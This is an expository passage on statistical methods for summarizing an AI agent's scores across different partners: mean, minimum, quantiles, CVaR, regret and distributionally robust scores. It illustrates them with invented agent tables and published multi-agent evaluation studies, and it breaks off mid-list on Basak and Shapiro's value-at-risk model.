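# Summarizing how an AI agent fares across different partners: quantiles, conditional value at risk, regret and distributionally robust scores

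## From a table of partner scores to a single number

An AI agent that negotiates, trades, drives or shares a task will meet people and other agents that its developers did not choose, and its results depend partly on them. A negotiating agent may strike good deals with people who return favours and lose badly to people who exploit trust. Evaluators therefore test an agent with many partners and record a score for each partner. Anyone comparing two agents, or arguing that one is safe to release, usually has to reduce those scores to one number, and the method chosen can change which agent ranks first.

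The two simplest choices are the mean and the minimum. Four others fall between them: lower quantiles (the score below which a stated share of partners falls), conditional value at risk (the average over a stated share of partners with the lowest scores), worst-case regret (the largest shortfall from the best possible result with a partner) and distributionally robust scores (the lowest mean over a range of plausible partner populations).

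The focal agent is the agent under test. A partner is any other agent or person it interacts with in a test, whether friendly or hostile. Papers also use the terms co-player, teammate and opponent. The score is the focal agent's average result with one partner over repeated episodes, where an episode is one complete run of the task. Higher scores are better, so when a test measures harm, the score is minus the harm. The partner mix is the share of encounters with each type of partner.

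### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, shows where such scores come from. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes each test, called a scenario, as a substrate combined with a background population. The substrate is the physical side of the game, meaning its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of pre-trained bots that fill some of the players' seats, and copies of the focal agent fill the rest.

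Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, describe the procedure in two phases. During training, the developer has unrestricted access to the game, and may even change its rewards or show the agent extra information, but has no access to the background bots. During testing, the developer freezes the agent and pairs it with those bots. The result for a scenario is the average return per focal player, excluding the bots' returns.

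Hiding the bots matters because agents that train together adapt to one another's habits. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on the group's reward instead of their own. In a stag hunt, a game where cooperation pays only if others join in, two of these agents did about as well in training as their self-interested counterparts, then fell closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest for language-model agents in which something similar may have happened. Several entrants reported much higher scores on the public development scenarios than in the final evaluation. On the 14 held-out scenarios the average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agents'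 average approached 0.9 in one scenario and was poor in most.

The second version of Melting Pot, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, present, has more than 50 games and more than 250 scenarios. One game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. Its ten scenarios amount to a small catalogue of partners:

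- a partner who nearly always cooperates, one who nearly always defects, and one who may be of either kind
- a partner who cooperates for a while and then switches to defection
- two grim reciprocators, who cooperate until the focal agent has defected once (or, in the milder version, twice) and then defect for good
- two tit-for-tat players, who answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, one of them with occasional slips
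- two partners who begin by exploiting the focal agent and turn to tit-for-tat only if it punishes them

In a two-player game like this, a scenario gives roughly one score for one partner type, but some scenarios mix types. In one rock-paper-scissors test, the opponent is a fixed-strategy player three times in four and an adaptive one otherwise, so the recorded score is already an average over two types. In games with many players, focal agents may outnumber the bots, and then most of the score reflects how well copies of the agent do with each other.

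Raw returns from different games are on different scales, so Agapiou and colleagues rescale them within each scenario, giving the worst agent 0 and the best 1, and then average the rescaled scores over each game's scenarios. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best an "exploiter" trained directly on that one scenario. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of a later Melting Pot contest, keeps this baseline range fixed for new entrants, so a score above 1 means that an entrant beat the best baseline. Rescaling can make poor results look good. In the game Coins, the random agent does so badly that every trained agent looks good after rescaling, although none of them learned to cooperate.

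### Where the weights come from

That last average gives every scenario the same weight, which implies a particular mix of partners even if nobody chose it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, six of the ten scenarios involve a partner who can reciprocate, so an equal-weight average reflects a population where 60% of partners can. If the designers had written one grim reciprocator instead of two, the share would be five in nine.

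For a claim about deployment, the weights should come from an estimate of which partners the agent will meet, perhaps based on usage logs or a limited trial. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *ZSC-Eval* for agents that must cooperate with strangers. They note that automatically generated test partners tend to cluster around a few behaviours, which inflates the scores of agents that suit the common ones. They therefore select partners that call for different responses from the focal agent. This tests the agent against more kinds of behaviour, but it does not establish how common each kind will be.

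Simulated people are a doubtful source for estimating the partner mix. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five open-source language models with an existing set of human data. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Three of the models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, and the other two cooperated more when partners were shuffled. An evaluator who used any of these models to estimate the mix would have missed the drop. The human data also show that the same population can look like a different partner mix when the terms of the encounter change.

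### Three agents and five kinds of partner

The rest of the discussion uses the following example, with invented numbers. Three agents are candidates for a job that involves sharing work with strangers, and scores run from 0 to 100. Reciprocators treat the agent as it treats them. Unconditional cooperators help the agent whatever it does. Erratic partners are hard to predict, exploiters take what they can from a trusting agent, and saboteurs try to make the work fail even when that hurts them too. The last column gives the highest score any behaviour could achieve with each type of partner.

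| Partner type | Share of encounters | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 50% | 90 | 66 | 82 | 90 |
| Unconditional cooperators | 20% | 90 | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Erratic partners | 15% | 60 | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| Exploiters | 10% | 10 | 38 | 30 | 40 |
| Saboteurs | 5% | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Agent A does very well with well-disposed partners and very badly with exploiters. Agent B is guarded with everyone, so it gives up much of the joint benefit but gets nearly all that any agent could get from the two hostile types. Agent C scores between them on most rows but gets nothing from saboteurs.

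### The mean

The mean is the sum of w × s over all partner types, where w is a type's share and s is the agent's score with that type. For Agent A this is 45 + 18 + 9 + 1 + 0.2, or 73.2. Agent B's mean is 60.0 and Agent C's is 69.6, so A ranks first by this measure.

A mean is the right quantity when encounters are numerous, each one matters little, and gains with one partner make up for losses with another, because it then measures what the operator will get over time. It becomes a problem when losses fall on people whom the gains do not compensate. A fails almost totally with hostile partners, who make up 15% of its encounters. If its developers repaired this completely, raising its scores to 40 with exploiters and 10 with saboteurs, its mean would rise by only 3.3 points. By comparison, A's advantage over B with reciprocators alone contributes 12 points to the difference between their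 means.

The mean also depends heavily on the weights. If the evaluator drops the estimated mix and counts all five types equally, as a Melting Pot average would, the means become 50.8 for A, 48.4 for B and 51.2 for C, so Agent C now comes first.

Published results show the same instability. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired six language models with one another in social dilemmas, games that set private gain against the common good. They note that their plain average assumes a population in which all six are equally common. They also let the population evolve over 1,000 steps, with better-scoring models gaining share from worse ones. In a public goods game where players could first agree on payments to each other, Qwen3-30B was second-best in the even population and second-worst in the evolved one. Leibo and colleagues had cautioned, about their own league table,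 that any ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total.

### The minimum

The minimum is the lowest score in the column, regardless of the shares. It is 4 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks highest on this measure.

Villin and colleagues present both the equal-weight average and the minimum over scenarios, and suggest using the minimum when an agent must not fall below some threshold, as with casualties in surgery. They also prove that the minimum equals the lowest mean score possible under any mix of partners. That lowest mean occurs when the mix contains only the worst partner. Errors in the estimated partner shares therefore can't make the true mean lower than the minimum, but the agent may never face a mix close to that one.

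In the example, the minimum compares the three agents only by their scores with saboteurs. Saboteurs account for one encounter in twenty, but the minima would be the same if they accounted for one in a million. No agent can score above 10 with them, so the comparison uses only a tenth of the scale. Without saboteurs in the test, the minima would be 10, 38 and 30, and C would move from last place to second. If the test included one more partner with whom every agent scored zero, all three would tie. Adding partners can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, so an evaluator who searches widely for difficult partners will tend to report a lower score for the same agent than one who searches less.

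In practice, some partners reduce every agent to the same level, or seem to. Agapiou and colleagues list sixteen scenarios in which the specially trained exploiter did no better than random play. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the others because it stayed out of the way of competent bots. But five of the sixteen scenarios are from a rock-paper-scissors game, and when the researchers trained a different kind of exploiter for those, it did very well. So a score near the floor may reflect the partner or the agent, and the minimum alone doesn't show which.

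### Variation between partners and between episodes

Each entry in a score table is already an average over episodes, and this averaging can remove the very disasters that a cautious evaluator is looking for. Take two further agents, each tested with ten equally common partners for ten episodes apiece. Agent P scores 100 in every episode with nine of the partners and 0 in every episode with the tenth. Agent Q scores 100 in nine episodes and 0 in one with each of the ten partners. Pool the hundred episodes and the agents are indistinguishable, with ninety results of 100 and ten of 0. The per-partner scores look quite different:

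| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Scores by partner | nine of 100, one of 0 | ten of 90 |
| Lowest partner score | 0 | 90 |
| Average of the worst tenth of episodes | 0 | 0 |

The law of total variance splits total variance into a sum of two terms, the variance of the partners' average scores and the average variance of scores across episodes with a single partner. The total is 900 for both agents, but it comes entirely from differences between partners for P and entirely from differences between episodes with the same partner for Q.

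Researchers who study the statistics of language-model testing use the same split, with test questions in place of partners and repeated answers in place of episodes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats variation between questions as a fixed property of the population they come from, which repetition cannot reduce. Repetition does average out the variation between repeated answers, which can be large. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually adds more noise to the comparison than variation between questions.

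Current agents are far from consistent. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, gave four agents three independent episodes on each test world they attempted. For the two that attempted all 80 worlds, roughly two thirds of the variance lay between worlds and one third between repeats of the same world. The two leading agents attempted 20 worlds, and one of them, Claude, solved 9, 8 and 12 in its three rounds. These tasks did not involve partners, but nothing suggests that adding a partner who also behaves unpredictably would make results steadier. Tests with partners therefore need several partners and repeated episodes with each. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), for instance, paired its agent with 24 partners it had not met in training and ran 20 episodes with each.

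Whether P or Q is more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Agent P always fails the same one of its ten partners, so trying again never helps that person. Agent Q treats all ten alike, and a second attempt usually succeeds. But if a single episode can do irreversible damage, Q exposes all ten partners to it, and a table of ten scores of 90 doesn't show this. The evaluator then has to keep and summarise the individual episodes.

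## Stating the safety claim the number must support

The claim that Agent B is safe with strangers is too vague to show which summary to use. A more precise version is that, with 95% confidence, partners with whom Agent B averages less than 30 points will make up at most 10% of its encounters in the first three months. This version specifies a measured quantity, a class of partners, their frequency, a threshold and a confidence level. Changing any of these can change which summary fits or whether the agent passes.

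### What a claim has to specify

The safety claim can be about the agent's average result with each partner or its result in a single episode. It should be about single episodes when one episode can do irreversible harm, as with Agent Q.

The claim must also define the class of partners. "Strangers" could mean signed-in customers, or anyone on the internet, including people who attack agents for fun. The claim may also cover only the partners in the test, or a wider population that they represent. *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy over the broader universe of similar questions. The second has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Similarly, two agents can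 differ significantly on the 24 partners in a test but not on the population those partners represent.

Frequency can mean a share of people or a share of encounters. If 1% of users are exploiters and each returns ten times as often as other users, exploiters account for about 9% of encounters. The partner mix is weighted by encounters, so a claim about the share of people harmed needs different weights.

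The threshold has to come from a judgment, made outside the test, about what result would be unacceptable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two limits from older industries. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. SIL 4, the strictest grade in an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires the probability of a dangerous failure to stay below 1 in 100,000. Both limits apply to a defined kind of failure, and the aviation target also specifies a unit of exposure, the flight hour.

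The claim includes a confidence level because a test only samples partners and episodes. If an agent violates the claim, a test at 95% confidence would pass it at most one time in twenty.

The evaluator should write all this down before seeing the results. Agents A, B and C each come first on a different summary, so an evaluator who chooses the summary afterwards can choose which agent wins. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from January 2026, puts defining objectives before running tests and analysing the results.

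### Six claims and the summaries that match them

| Claim | Summary | Needed besides the scores |
|---|---|---|
| No partner in a class pushes the score below x | Minimum | An argument that the tests covered the class |
| At most a share α of partners push the score below x | Lower quantile at level α | The partner mix |
| No group making up at least α of the mix averages below x | CVaR (conditional value at risk) at level α | The partner mix |
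| Total expected harm stays within a budget | Mean | The partner mix and the number of encounters |
| The average stays at x or above if the mix shifts by at most ε | Distributionally robust score | An estimated mix and a measure of distance from it |
| The agent never falls more than r short of what was attainable | Worst-case regret | The best attainable score with each partner |

The first claim looks the simplest but needs the most evidence, because it covers every partner in the class, while a test yields only the lowest score among the partners tried. If the class is six named language models, the evaluator can test all six. For a larger class, there may be a proof, or a determined search in which people or trained attackers tried to push the score lower and failed. A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof or a test of every partner, and how much weaker depends on how hard the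 searchers tried.

The class must also exclude partners who can make any agent fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. A partner free to do anything could stand at the serving point and keep any agent's score at zero. So no agent can meet a useful threshold with every possible partner.

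If the lower quantile at level α is x or higher, then partners with whom the agent scores below x make up less than α of the mix. The table's wording, "at most α", is slightly looser, and the difference matters when the share is exactly α. For example, exactly 15% of Agent A's encounters are with partners with whom it scores below 60, so "at most 15% score below 60" is true, yet its lower quantile at 15% is only 10. In such boundary cases, an evaluator should check the share directly.

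The CVaR claim covers every sufficiently large group, including groups that nobody thought to name. Agent B's worst tenth consists of all the saboteurs and half of the exploiters, and its average there is 24. Any other tenth of B's encounters built from the table's rows averages at least that. The guarantee doesn't account for differences within a row, though. If people writing in a second language get worse results within every partner type, each row averages their results with everyone else's, and CVaR computed from the table won't show the gap.

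An operator with a harm budget of 500 minor incidents over an expected 100,000 encounters needs an average of no more than 0.005 incidents per encounter. The actual total will vary around its expected value, so an operator who must never exceed 500 incidents needs a lower average.

### Which claims follow from which

For any one agent and mix, and any level α, the minimum is at most CVaR, and CVaR is at most both the lower quantile and the mean. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, which gives the first part. Every score in the worst share α is at or below the quantile, so their average is too. Adding the remaining, better partners can only raise the average, which puts CVaR at or below the mean. Agent B at the 10% level shows the pattern:

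| Minimum | CVaR at 10% | Lower quantile at 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 38 | 60 |

A quantile can be above or below the mean. Agent A's mean is 73.2, while its lower quantile at 20% is 60 and its median is 90.

A claim that one summary is at least x also holds for any larger summary. If the agent scores at least x with every partner in the class, then every group averages at least x, at most a share α of partners score below x, and the mean is at least x. The mean is also at least x under every mix drawn from that class, so the distributionally robust claim holds too. A CVaR claim implies the mean claim and the quantile claim at the same level. A distributionally robust claim implies the mean claim if the estimated mix is among those it covers.

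The other implications fail:

- From the quantile to CVaR or the mean. Suppose saboteurs could do much more damage and Agent B's score with them dropped from 10 to minus 1,000. Its lower quantile at 10% would still be 38. Its mean would fall to 9.5 and its CVaR to minus 481.
- From the mean to the quantile or CVaR. Agent A has the highest mean of the three agents, but its lower quantile at 10% is 10 and its CVaR is 7.
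- From CVaR to the minimum. Agent B's worst tenth averages 24, and saboteurs still hold it to 10.
- From a distributionally robust score to the quantile or CVaR. The worst change that moves five percentage points of Agent A's encounters sends them from its best partners to saboteurs, and its mean falls only to 68.9. Its worst tenth still averages 7.
- From CVaR to a distributionally robust score. A large enough shift towards saboteurs takes Agent B's mean close to 10, well below its CVaR of 24.

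Regret differs from all of these because it compares the agent's score with the best attainable score. With saboteurs, Agent B scores only 10, but its regret is zero because no agent could score higher. Conversely, an agent that scores 50 with every partner when 100 was attainable has a respectable minimum but a regret of 50. A limit on regret guarantees a minimum score only when the attainable scores are known. If at least b is attainable with every partner and regret never exceeds r, no score can be lower than b − r.

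### What happens at scale

Even if only a small share of partners cause failures, an agent that has many encounters can be very likely to fail. Suppose 1% of partners trigger a failure. If encounters are independent, the chance of meeting at least one such partner in n encounters is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 99.996% for 1,000 encounters. The expected number of failures is ten. The claim "at most 1% of partners cause a failure" can therefore be true of an agent that will almost certainly fail within its first thousand encounters. To reduce the chance of any failure in those encounters to 1%, the share of such partners would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

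Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem for single questions put to a model. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of questions, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each question they define the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, and they build several measures of risk from these probabilities. One is the highest probability among the questions asked. Another is the share of questions whose probability exceeds a threshold, which is the counterpart of a quantile claim. Their aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high when the other two are low. If every question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, the highest probability is 0.01% and no question exceeds a threshold of 1%, but the chance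 of at least one bad answer in 100,000 questions is above 99.99%.

Small chances of this kind are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each complying harmfully with 1.6% of requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, the Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and the Qwen model to 63.9%.

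The chance of at least one harmful output is easy to confuse with the average number of harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. That makes one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have several.

The chance of failure also depends on whether the encounters are independent. If the thousand encounters come from 100 partners who return ten times each, there are only 100 independent draws, and the chance of meeting at least one partner the agent fails with drops to about 63%. But each such partner causes ten failures. Hostile partners may also tell each other what works, in which case the share who cause failures could rise above 1% after the first day.

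### The case for the mean and the case for tails

Expected harm is the only one of these summaries that is easy to scale. It doubles when the number of encounters doubles, whether or not the encounters are independent. It can also be added across systems, and the strongest argument for using it rests on this property.

The argument comes from industrial safety, where regulators sometimes plot how often accidents kill n or more people and reject a system if its curve crosses a fixed limit at any n. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such limits lead to unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts, and proposed minimising average harm instead. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example in which the limit allows 1/n accidents a year that kill n or more. One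 system has an accident every ten years that kills 10 people, and another has one every hundred years that kills 100. Each system's curve just reaches the limit. If the two are counted as one system with a combined limit of 2/n, the joint curve never exceeds 55% of the limit, so the pair passes with a wide margin although neither system has changed. Expected deaths are one a year for each system and two for the pair, as consistency requires.

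A limit of this type is close to a quantile claim at every level of severity at once, so the objection also applies to agents. A developer subject to such a limit could make it easier to meet by filing two products as a single service.

Tail measures also exclude results outside the tail. If Agent A's score with reciprocators, who account for half of all encounters, fell from 90 to 61, its mean would fall by 14.5 points but its CVaR at 10% would stay at 7. This makes tail measures a poor guide when harms are small, frequent and possible to compensate, such as minor overcharges.

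In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argue against summarizing risk by its mean. They call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. They define risk as the full list of what can happen, how likely each event is and how bad it would be. Reducing that list to a mean discards most of the information. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, note that when nearly all of an AI agent's runs are harmless, its expected cost can look small even if the rare costs are extreme.

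A very small mean limits the tail somewhat. If harm is never negative and averages m, the worst share α of encounters can't average more than m/α. With an average harm of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst 1% of encounters therefore average at most 0.01. But the limit loosens as α shrinks, and the worst one in 10,000 encounters could all cause the maximum harm.

Evans and Verlander have a further reply, because they want to minimise expected disutility, which can count one accident with 100 deaths as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. On this view, if a mean understates catastrophe, the remedy is to measure harm on a better scale and still take the average.

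### A safety score that averages a tail

Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on a general assistant benchmark and a customer-service simulation. They averaged consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score. They left out safety, calling violations a "tail phenomenon", because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1%.

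Their safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity. A language model judge reads each run and grades any violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). A run with several violations gets the grade of the worst one. The product of probability and expected severity is the average severity over all runs, with clean runs counted as zero, so the safety score is itself a mean. The agent in their example would score 0.99. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who reject in their paper the definition of risk as probability times severity.

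In these invented records, one agent has frequent minor violations and the other has rare severe ones. The lower rows show severity, so smaller numbers are better there.

| | Frequent and minor | Rare and severe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with a violation | 10% | 2.5% |
| Severity of each violation | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Safety score | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Worst severity | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Average severity, worst 10% of runs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
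| Average severity, worst 5% of runs | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Severity at the 5% quantile | 0.25 | 0 |

Both agents get the same safety score, which supports the critics of the mean. But CVaR at 10% also ties them, and only a level below 10% reveals the severe violations. The 5% quantile is worse than the mean here because it shows no violations for the second agent, whose violations are too rare to reach that level. Anyone using a tail measure therefore needs to choose α to suit the rarity of the harm that worries them.

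The scale is part of the problem, as Evans and Verlander's reply would suggest. It counts a high-severity violation as four low ones, and no violation can count for more. If a high violation counted as 10, average severity would be 0.025 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, and the mean would separate them easily. The choice of weights would then decide the result, and people may find it harder to agree on how many small errors equal one deleted database than on a limit for deleted databases.

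Rabanser and colleagues also publish enough detail to tell such agents apart, and that detail is more useful for a safety claim than the product. They report the rate of compliance and the severity of violations separately, break down the customer-service violations by grade, and recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), members of the same group ask for worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity to be reported alongside averages.

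### When the measured mean misses the rare case

A test's mean can miss a rare harm entirely. If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance per encounter, about 90% of tests with 1,000 encounters will contain no example of it, and the mean in those tests will be the same as if the failure did not exist.

In the extended abstract of their 2021 paper, Knott and colleagues say that they care about average reward in deployment, but they argue against it as a metric because nobody can measure it beforehand. People change their behaviour once an agent is in use, and a user study of any reasonable size will miss unusual cases that a large user base eventually meets.

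They borrowed a remedy from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests, small checks that a program gives the right output on a tricky input. Their version places an Overcooked agent in a situation where the right action is obvious to a person, such as these:

- The partner is carrying soup to the serving point and the agent is in the way, so the agent should move.
- The partner stands still, as if away from the keyboard, so the agent should notice and take over its tasks.
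- Someone has left finished soup on a counter, so the agent should pick it up and deliver it.

Each test has several variants with different starting positions, since irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does. The score is the share of 50 attempts that succeed. For comparison, the researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with.

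The two measures often gave different results. Starting training episodes from positions in games between people raised the test scores, while average reward stayed level or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of simulated partner raised average reward but barely changed the test scores. An evaluator with only the average would have rejected the first change and overrated the second. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. A hand-built planning agent reached 86% on unusual situations and 95% on the partner tests that required no memory.

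A unit test supports a claim of the first type, that no partner in a class pushes the result below some level, but only for a very narrow class, such as partners who stand still in this kitchen. Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect score would not establish robustness, because the list of tests is never complete. They also average the tests in each category into one score, so an agent can fail one test every time and still score well, which is the weakness they set out to avoid. A developer who wants to claim that the agent copes with idle partners needs the result of the idle-partner test itself. Average returns are still a standard measure in this field, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports them for each Overcooked kitchen, with other trained agents and simulated people as partners.

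## Lower quantiles and conditional value at risk

The lower quantile at level α is the smallest score x such that partners with scores of x or less make up at least a share α of the mix. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average score over the worst share α of the mix. Banks call the lower quantile "value at risk" and CVaR "expected shortfall".

To compute the quantile and CVaR, the evaluator sorts the partner types from the lowest score to the highest and adds up their shares until the total reaches α. The quantile is the score at that point. For CVaR, the evaluator multiplies each score up to that point by its type's share, adds the products and divides by α. The total usually passes α partway through a type, so only the part of that type's share needed to reach α counts.

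Agent A's worst 20% of encounters include all those with saboteurs (5% of encounters, at a score of 4) and exploiters (10%, at a score of 10). The remaining 5% are with erratic partners, at a score of 60. Erratic partners make up 15% of all encounters, so only a third of that share counts. The 20% quantile is therefore 60, and the CVaR is (0.05 × 4 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.05 × 60) / 0.20, or 21.

| Level α | Quantile: A | B | C | CVaR: A | B | C |
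|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 38 | 30 | 7 | 24 | 15 |
| 20% | 60 | 58 | 64 | 21 | 36 | 31 |
| 50% | 90 | 66 | 80 | 56.4 | 52.4 | 57.2 |
| 100% | 90 | 70 | 82 | 73.2 | 60.0 | 69.6 |

Each agent needs its own sorted list. Agent B does worse with reciprocators than with unconditional cooperators, while the reverse is true for Agent C, so the worst halves of their lists contain different partners.

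A common shortcut averages every score at or below the quantile without splitting the last type. For Agent B at 10%, this would count all the exploiters, so the average would cover 15% of encounters and come to 28.7 instead of 24. When partners are individuals, the last one may also need to be split. With 24 equally common partners, the worst tenth is 2.4 partners, so the evaluator adds the two lowest scores and 0.4 times the third, then divides by 2.4.

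Much of the literature measures losses, where higher is worse. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) converts between the two conventions by reversing the sign of every score, applying the loss measure and reversing the sign of the result. Papers also define the CVaR level differently. In some, CVaR at 0.95 is the average over the worst 5%. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses α for the tail share itself, as here, so α = 1 gives the ordinary mean.

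### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR can also be calculated without sorting. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved a formula for losses that, rewritten for scores, is:

CVaR at level α = the maximum over t of [ t − (1/α) × the average of max(t − s, 0) ]

Here s is the score with a partner, t is a trial threshold, and the average is weighted by the partner mix. The second term penalizes the amount by which scores fall short of t.

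For Agent B at the 10% level, only the scores with saboteurs fall below a threshold of 30, each by 20 points. The average shortfall across all partners is 0.05 × 20 = 1. Dividing by 0.10 gives a penalty of 10, so the result is 30 − 10 = 20. A threshold of 38 gives 38 − 14 = 24. At a threshold of 50, the scores with exploiters also fall short, and the result drops to 18. The result is highest at 38, which is B's 10% quantile, and that maximum of 24 is B's CVaR.

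Raising t by one point adds one point to the first term and adds the share of partners below t, divided by α, to the penalty. This increases the formula's value while that share is below α and decreases it once the share is above α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. The formula also splits the partner type at the boundary, counting only the portion needed to bring the share to α.

The formula is most useful for designing an agent or a portfolio, not just grading one, because the designer can search over designs and thresholds together without first computing the quantile for each design. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that for a portfolio with a finite set of sampled market outcomes, this search becomes a linear programme, which standard software solves easily. Optimising the quantile instead, using the same samples, can involve many local optima, so a search may stop at a poor one.

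Their proof assumed a continuous distribution of losses. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the theory to distributions with jumps, which arise whenever an analyst works from a finite set of scenarios, such as a table with five partner types.

For some distributions, the quantile and CVaR give the same ranking. Rockafellar and Uryasev found that if losses are normally distributed and the portfolio must earn a fixed average return, the same portfolio minimises value at risk, CVaR and variance. By the same reasoning, two agents with equal means and normally distributed scores would rank the same way by the quantile and by CVaR, at any level below one half. But partner scores often come in clumps. Agent A's scores, for example, are 90, 90, 60, 10 and 4.

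### Choosing the level

Agent B has the best CVaR for α below about 0.33, Agent C for α between about 0.33 and 0.55, and Agent A for α above 0.55. Agent B has the best quantile at levels up to 15%, Agent C from 15% to 30%, and Agent A above 30%. The ranking depends on the level, so the evaluator should fix the level before seeing the results and be able to justify it.

One way to justify a choice of α is by the size of the smallest group that the operator is unwilling to fail. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest using a known group as a guide. In a medical dataset, they wanted good predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over, so they set α at 5%, the share of the data made up by the least represented of those groups. An operator who would not accept poor treatment of a customer group that accounts for 3% of encounters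 needs an α of 3% or less. Finance commonly uses 10%, 5% and 1%, but those conventions are for trading losses and don't justify using the same levels for an agent.

The evaluator can also fix a minimum acceptable score and solve for α. Li and colleagues define a certificate, α*, as the smallest group size at which the worst group's average is still acceptable, so a smaller α* is better. If the minimum is 30, α* is about 16% for Agent B, 19% for C and 26% for A. Any group that makes up at least 16% of Agent B's encounters therefore averages 30 or more. The evaluator has to choose the threshold, but a safety claim has to include one anyway.

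Quantiles are also more sensitive than CVaR to the exact choice of α. When α rises from 15% to 16%, Agent A's quantile jumps from 10 to 60, while its CVaR rises from 8 to 11.25. An error in the estimated partner mix can have the same effect. With α at 15%, estimating the share of hostile partners at 14% instead of 15% would raise A's quantile by 50 points. When scores are clustered, an evaluator who reports a quantile should report it at several nearby levels.

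### What a quantile leaves out

A quantile depends only on how many partners score below it, not how far below, so Agent B's 10% quantile would stay at 38 even if its score with saboteurs fell to −1,000.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example in which value at risk and CVaR rank two controllers in opposite orders. The first controller has a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, value at risk is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so the second ranks as safer. CVaR at that level is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

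A quantile limit can also make the hidden losses larger. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who maximises expected utility but must keep the probability of ending below a certain level of wealth, the floor, at or under α. They compared this investor with one who has no limit and one who must stay above the floor in every case. The best strategy under the limit divides the possible outcomes into three ranges:

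- In good markets, the investor behaves much like someone without a limit.
- In moderately bad markets, the investor buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor.
- In the worst markets, whose total probability is exactly α, the investor buys no protection at all, because protection there costs the most.

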